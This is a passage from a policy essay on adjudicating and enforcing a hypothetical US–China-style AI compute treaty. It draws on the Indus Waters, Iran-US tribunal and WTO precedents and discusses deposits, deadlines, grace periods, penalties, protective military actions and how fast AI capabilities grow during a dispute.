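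Both referees have continued their work. In May 2026 the court ruled on how to calculate maximum pondage, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). India does not recognize the ruling, and Lino still has to decide how much pondage each of the two plants may have.

### Carrying on without India

India welcomed Lino's decision and promised to continue with his proceedings, as Asianet Newsable's *India welcomes Neutral Expert's decision on Indus Waters Treaty* (2025) reported. Three months later, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and announced it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". The treaty does not provide for abeyance, and under its terms it stays in force until the two governments ratify another treaty to end it.

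India asked Lino to pause his timetable. Both governments agreed that he had no authority to judge the abeyance, so he considered only the timetable. In a letter of June 17, which the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025) sent on his behalf, he refused, because a pause would have let one party decide alone when the proceedings stopped and resumed. India, which had started the case, then withdrew from it.

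Lino held a hearing in November 2025 with only Pakistan present. He sent India the transcript and invited comments, but received none. The following month he turned down Pakistan's request for a quick decision on part of the Ratle design, because the parts of a dam depend on each other and he might overlook something by judging them separately (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2025).

He is also having Pakistan's computer models of the river tested instead of taking its word. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026) assigns the work to four engineers from a French company. Pakistan claims that India could clear sediment from the Ratle reservoir without the deep outlets India is building. The engineers will first check whether the models reproduce the actual sediment buildup behind Baglihar, then vary the models' assumptions and apply the models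 to Ratle. Both governments receive the instructions, models and data, and may question the engineers.

This is possible because India left only after it had filed its arguments, supplied measurements from Baglihar and hosted a site visit. India boycotted the court from the beginning, so the court could visit only a Pakistani plant.

Delay is the bigger problem. According to Pakistan's account of India's construction schedule, the concrete will reach the crests of the disputed spillways by mid-February 2027, after which changing them would be "difficult, expensive and potentially impossible". Lino noted press reports that the work was running late but found them vague. His decision is not due until July 2027, almost eleven years after India asked for it.

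The court tried to close this gap on August 31, 2026. It ruled that the treaty still binds India and barred India from pouring concrete at Ratle above specified levels until 90 days after Lino's decision, according to *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *India rejects Hague arbitration award, insists Indus Waters Treaty remains suspended* (2026) reported that the judges were unanimous. India replied that the "illegally constituted" court had no say over India's decisions, according to ThePrint. In October, India's terms had not changed, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026).

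### Tribunals and who can leave a seat empty

Iran and the United States had no diplomatic relations when they agreed in January 1981 to set up a claims tribunal in The Hague, as part of the deal that ended the hostage crisis. Each government appoints three of the nine members. Those six choose three neutral members, and an outside authority appoints them if the six cannot agree. Most cases go to a chamber of three with a neutral chair, whose vote usually decides the case if the other two side with the governments that appointed them.

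The tribunal survived serious conflicts among its members. In 1983 an Iranian member stopped taking part in his chamber's work, and his two colleagues issued awards without him. The next year two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish judge, and hearings stopped for months until Iran replaced them. The tribunal has nevertheless dealt with nearly all of its roughly 4,000 claims, helped by Iran's desire to recover its frozen assets and by the settlement, which set aside a billion dollars of them to pay American claimants. State A and State B would have no such fund, so the tribunal is better evidence about how to appoint judges than about whether the loser will comply.

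The World Trade Organization's two rules for appointing adjudicators show how much depends on the choice of rule. If the parties to a trade dispute cannot agree within 20 days on the panel that will first hear it, either can ask the organization's director-general to choose the panel. Panels have continued to work. Appointments to the Appellate Body, which had seven members with four-year terms, needed the consent of every government in the organization. One government could therefore block an appointment, although the same treaty made it almost impossible for one government to block a ruling. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their powers, treated their own rulings as precedents and missed deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. The last member left in November 2020.

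China, the European Union and others, but not the United States, have since agreed on a substitute in which three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear appeals.

| Body | Who appoints | If one government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| SALT and START commissions | Each side, its own delegation | The commission cannot meet |
| Test-ban data center | Member states choose the head, who hires the staff | Existing staff carry on, but stations may stop sending data |
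| Indus neutral expert | Both governments | The World Bank appoints him |
| Iran–US tribunal | Each side a third; those members choose the rest | An outside authority fills the neutral seats |
| WTO panels | The parties | The director-general appoints them |
| WTO Appellate Body | All member governments, by consensus | The seat stays empty |

### Terms for an AI referee

State A and State B would need an appointing authority that neither controls. The World Bank would be unsuitable because its president is by custom an American. The two states could avoid most of this problem by agreeing on a pool of engineers when they sign the treaty, before either knows who will be accused of what, and drawing names by lot for each case. Members should stay in the pool until they are replaced, so that neither state can empty it by refusing to approve successors. An outside official should hold the draw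 within a fixed number of days, with no power to postpone it.

Drawing three people would be safer than drawing one. Suppose the pool has twelve members and State A has secretly bribed two. A single referee would be one of the two with a probability of 17%. A panel of three that decides by majority would be under State A's control only if it included both, and the chance of that is

$$\frac{\binom{2}{2}\binom{10}{1}}{\binom{12}{3}} = \frac{10}{220} \approx 4.5\%.$$

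The treaty should list the questions that these engineers may answer and let them decide whether a question is on the list. Some entries would be easy to write, such as whether a hash matches or whether an output follows from its inputs. An entry on counting the computation in a training run would be harder. For example, the states might dispute whether the limit covers the computation an older model used to write training data for a new one. Either state would call this a legal question whenever the answer might hurt it. Lino's approach would let the engineers settle the point as part of the case.

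But his restriction to individual plants would work badly for AI training. India builds a few dams in a decade, while State A might train dozens of models in a year and contest the same point each time. A better rule would apply each answer to all later runs until a joint commission agreed to change it. Because the commission decides by consensus, a deadlock would then leave the existing answer in place instead of leaving the question open. To avoid a repeat of the Ratle dispute, the treaty should also bar parallel cases, whichever side files first.

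A referee who can continue without State A is not much use if State A withholds the evidence. Lino can learn about a river from old measurements and satellite images, but a referee with only State A's hashes could not rerun any training steps. State A is unlikely to hand over a complete record in advance, but it might agree to deliver the inputs for a few randomly chosen steps to a neutral center during every run, so that the referee would have at least something to check.

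State B's absence would do less harm. If it made a complaint and then stayed away, a neutral center could still rerun the disputed steps, and State A could clear its name.

The referee would also have to be fast. The dispute game could be over within days, but appointing a panel and hearing arguments about what counts as computation could take months. By then State A might already be using the model. The treaty could let the referee order State A to hold the model back during the dispute, but only for a short time, so that State B could not keep a rival's product off the market by complaining. In the Ratle dispute, the order to stop came from a court that India had never accepted. State A would find it harder to dismiss an order from engineers it had approved before any accusation.

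## What follows a ruling or a refusal to answer

State A will obey an order to hold a model back only if it loses something by disobeying. Commercial dispute games set the penalty in advance. Before the game starts, both parties lock up money in an account that a program controls. If one of them sends a false step or misses a deadline, the program takes its deposit without needing its consent and pays part of it to the other. Many designs destroy the rest, because a cheat could otherwise open a second account, challenge itself and get all its money back.

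Let $G$ be the gain from cheating, $D$ the deposit and $p$ the chance of getting caught. A company's customer rejects a false result, so a company that gets caught loses its gain as well as its deposit. Cheating is therefore a bad bet if

$$pD > (1-p)G.$$

With a 99% chance of detection, a deposit of about 1% of the gain is enough to deter cheating if the cheater forfeits the gain when caught. A state that trains a forbidden model is in a better position because it keeps the weights even after it loses a challenge. Deterrence then requires $pD > G$, where $p$ is the chance of detection, $D$ is the deposit and $G$ is the gain, so the deposit has to exceed the whole gain even if detection is certain.

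Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to hurt the cheater enough that complying is the rational choice. A treaty could get closer to this by reducing what a state gains from cheating. If every model in a monitored data center needs a valid training record, State A can run the forbidden model only on hidden machines, where it can serve far fewer users.

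### What could replace the money

Each state could place chips in a neutral data center as security. It could keep using them under supervision, so it would lose little as long as it complied. To discourage states from leaving the treaty they propose, Scher and colleagues similarly suggest placing key AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it. They estimate that 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a forbidden model were worth $10 billion to State A, the deposit would have to be at least 320,000 such chips, and State A would have to add more as they aged. The treaty should require the center to destroy forfeited chips instead of giving them to State B, which would otherwise profit from a false accusation.

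Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one from each bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. All of these would be faster and less clumsy than confiscating chips deposited in a neutral center, but they would also be less safe. State B could disable State A's computing in a crisis that had nothing to do with AI, and hackers might find the switch before either state used it.

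Suspending benefits requires no new hardware. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal on the pace of AI. The same threat could enforce the deal afterward, if the United States had not already restricted that trade for other reasons. A treaty could also create a benefit for this purpose, such as export licenses that one state issues each month as long as the other complies.

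The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how to keep a veto from protecting the accused. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite opposition from two permanent members, Russia and China. Those two called the return invalid, and the rule could not make them apply the sanctions. Iran did not let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

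State B's remaining option is to stop complying too. The general law of treaties allows this after a serious breach, and no third party has to enforce anything. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits either. That may have been fair, but it left both countries without the limits. If State B signed an AI treaty because it feared an uncontrolled race, punishing State A by joining the race would work against its own reason for signing.

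Proportionate retaliation would do less damage. If State A exceeded the limit by $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, as in the earlier example of the million hidden steps, State B could exceed it once by the same amount. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state couldn't retaliate by withdrawing, because it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

### When State A does not answer

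If silence had no consequences, a cheating State A would never lose. A deadline for each message is not enough, because with five days per message State A could stretch the 37 rounds of the earlier example over 185 days without being late. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, avoids this by giving each side a total of about a week for all its moves, which it can divide as it likes, as with a chess clock.

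But a state can fall silent for innocent reasons. Suppose that 5% of challenged states have cheated and that all of them stop answering, while 1% of honest states stop because of a fire, a power failure or an attack. The chance that a silent state has cheated is then

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.01}\approx 84\%.$$

If a grace period lets nine out of ten of the honest ones recover in time, the figure rises to 98%, so it makes the ruling more reliable as well as more lenient.

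The timetable below is one way to combine deadlines with a grace period. The 36-hour and five-day limits and the 24-hour limit for letting inspectors in come from Scher and colleagues' draft. The other numbers are suggestions. State A holds back the disputed model starting on the day of the challenge.

| Stage | Time allowed | If State A misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the challenge | 36 hours | The referee notifies both governments |
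| Explain and prepare the record | 5 days | The game starts anyway |
| Play the dispute game | 10 days in total for each side | Default ruling that the claim is unproven |
| Grace period for an outage or attack | One stop of up to 14 days, if State A reports the cause within 24 hours and admits inspectors within another 24 | The clock runs on as if it had never stopped |
| Reopen a default ruling | 30 days | State A loses its deposit |

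Suppose State B challenges a 60-day training run. The game starts on day 5, and State A needs just over three days of computing to answer every question. On day 6, State A reports that a fire has cut power to the building that holds its record. The inspectors arrive on day 7.

- **The fire is real.** The inspectors find a burned transformer, so the clock has stood still since day 6. Power returns on day 16. State A finishes the game on day 19 and clears its name.
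- **State A made it up.** The inspectors find that somebody switched the power off by hand. The clock has been running all along, and State A loses by default on day 15.
- **Nobody can tell.** State A blames hackers, and the logs are inconclusive. The clock starts again on day 20 with nine days left, and State A loses on day 29 if it still has not answered.

In the third case, a state that cheats gains two weeks, during which it cannot release the model. If State B has the same clock and grace period, the longest possible dispute lasts $5 + 2 \times (10+14) = 53$ days. Shortening the stages by a few hours would achieve little because, as Baker and colleagues point out, faster checking stops being useful once requests for clarification and political deliberation take days.

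The default ruling is only a finding that State A has not proved its claim, which is true whatever the reason for its silence. State B can also gain less by cutting a cable, since State A has another 30 days to produce the record. Losing the record itself should not excuse State A unless every copy is gone. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a model processes for a month costs about 0.01% as much as processing it, so the treaty could require copies in two cities. An attack that destroyed both copies would have to count as an exception.

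State A might also refuse because the disputed inputs are too secret to show anyone. It would then lose its deposit but keep the inputs secret, and State B would have to decide whether the deposit had been large enough.

### Ambiguous findings

Sometimes State A answers and the result is still unclear. The one-step check may find a false number that a faulty chip could have produced, or an informant may describe a training run that nobody can locate. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, starting with a request for clarification.

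The next step is a focused investigation. The inspectors take more samples, interview more staff or run new tests, but only where something looks suspicious. This is too expensive to do routinely, which Baker and colleagues see as an advantage because it gives State A a reason to keep its records in order. If the investigation fails, the two sides can let the tests release more than a yes or no, or let more people read State A's files. State A would have good reason to resist, because a few kilobytes could be enough to give away an algorithm.

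In extreme cases State B could demand a precautionary pause, in which State A switches off some or all of its AI chips until the investigation ends. The pause would stop any violation on declared machines but not on hidden ones. At the earlier price of $2 per GPU-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $67 million for two weeks. State B should have to pay this if the investigation clears State A, as a challenger in a commercial game loses its deposit for a false challenge. Wagman proposes that the two governments agree beforehand to slow or pause specified kinds of development when certain warning signs appear, such as an unusual rise in chip use. State A would find a pause easier to accept if it had approved the trigger in advance, though someone would still have to decide what counts as unusual.

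Finally, there are partial penalties, which Baker and colleagues suggest for a state that commits one large violation in many small, deniable pieces. Suppose the inspectors find ten mismatches and judge each to be 20% likely to be deliberate. If the treaty requires proof in every case, State A pays nothing. Yet if the mismatches are independent, the chance that at least one was deliberate is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

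A fifth of the full penalty for each of the ten would add up to two full penalties, which matches the two deliberate violations expected among them.

An honest state with faulty chips would face penalties too. How often depends on the rate of hardware faults, and estimates of that rate differ widely. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation, or 0.3 in a run of ten million GPU-hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated a hundred to a thousand silent errors in a run of that size. Their estimate covers a wider range of faults, and treaty drafters should plan for the higher figure. At that rate, partial penalties would amount to a tax on training unless the treaty exempted faults that a rerun shows to be harmless.

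### Protective actions

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft goes much further. It allows a state to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Except in an emergency, the state must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to annex territory or change a government, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

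The Executive Council reviews each action afterward, but it decides by consensus, so a power that bombed the other's data center could block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves regardless of any treaty, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. The first point is hard to deny, but the promise not to retaliate is not credible between two nuclear powers. None of the precedents the draft cites for sabotage or bombing involved a nuclear-armed target.

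One of those precedents also supports the main objection, that governments will attack or ignore a referee whose rulings can lead to bombing. In December 1998 the head of the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq reported that the country was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain began bombing a day later. Iraq did not let inspectors back in for almost four years, and press reports soon alleged that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy. Iran's inspections collapsed similarly after the attacks of June 2025. In both cases the bombing began soon after the inspectors' finding, whether or not the finding caused it.

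A referee in that position would have trouble doing its job even if it stayed in the country. State A would have a strong reason to bribe or threaten the referee's engineers, and an honest engineer might hesitate to report a false step if people could die as a result. Under the draft, the Council may recommend an attack after it finds a violation. It would be better to remove that power and attach only limited, automatic consequences to the ruling, such as losing chips or holding the model back. State B could still threaten force, but it would have to justify doing so itself.

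### How much AI changes during a ruling

The timetable's limits are short because AI develops quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organization METR, proposed measuring AI by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that an AI model completes half the time. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), puts the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months on METR's own tasks, which are largely about software. If that pace holds, the horizon grows by a factor of $2^{t/3.6}$ in $t$ months.

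| Length of the ruling | Doublings | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.28 | 1.2 times |
| 53 days, the longest dispute under the timetable | 0.48 | 1.4 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Five years | 16.7 | About 104,000 times |

The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast. It would turn a ten-hour task into one that takes a person about 500 working years, and nobody could test a model on a task that long.

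The one-year figure is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% change either way would put a year's growth at between 8 and 13 times. Fithian (2026) warns in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples are not always equally difficult, since going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. But he finds the relationship close to regular above 30 minutes, so his warning applies more to past progress than to the next few doublings.

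It is less certain whether horizons on test tasks reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. The pace of AI progress can also change while a case is pending. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

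Even at half the measured pace, a ruling that took a year would come too late to matter much for the disputed model, and one that took about six years, as Iran's case at the IAEA did, would have only historical value. Within that first year, State A would have trained the model's successors, perhaps using the disputed model to write their code or training data. An order to hold back a model should therefore also cover any model that State A builds with its help.

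By the same figures, a false accusation would set an honest State A back about half a doubling if the dispute took the full 53 days. State B could try to slow its rival down by filing one complaint after another. Fines would do little to deter a government, so the treaty could instead require State B, if it loses, to hold back its own next model for as long as State A had to wait.
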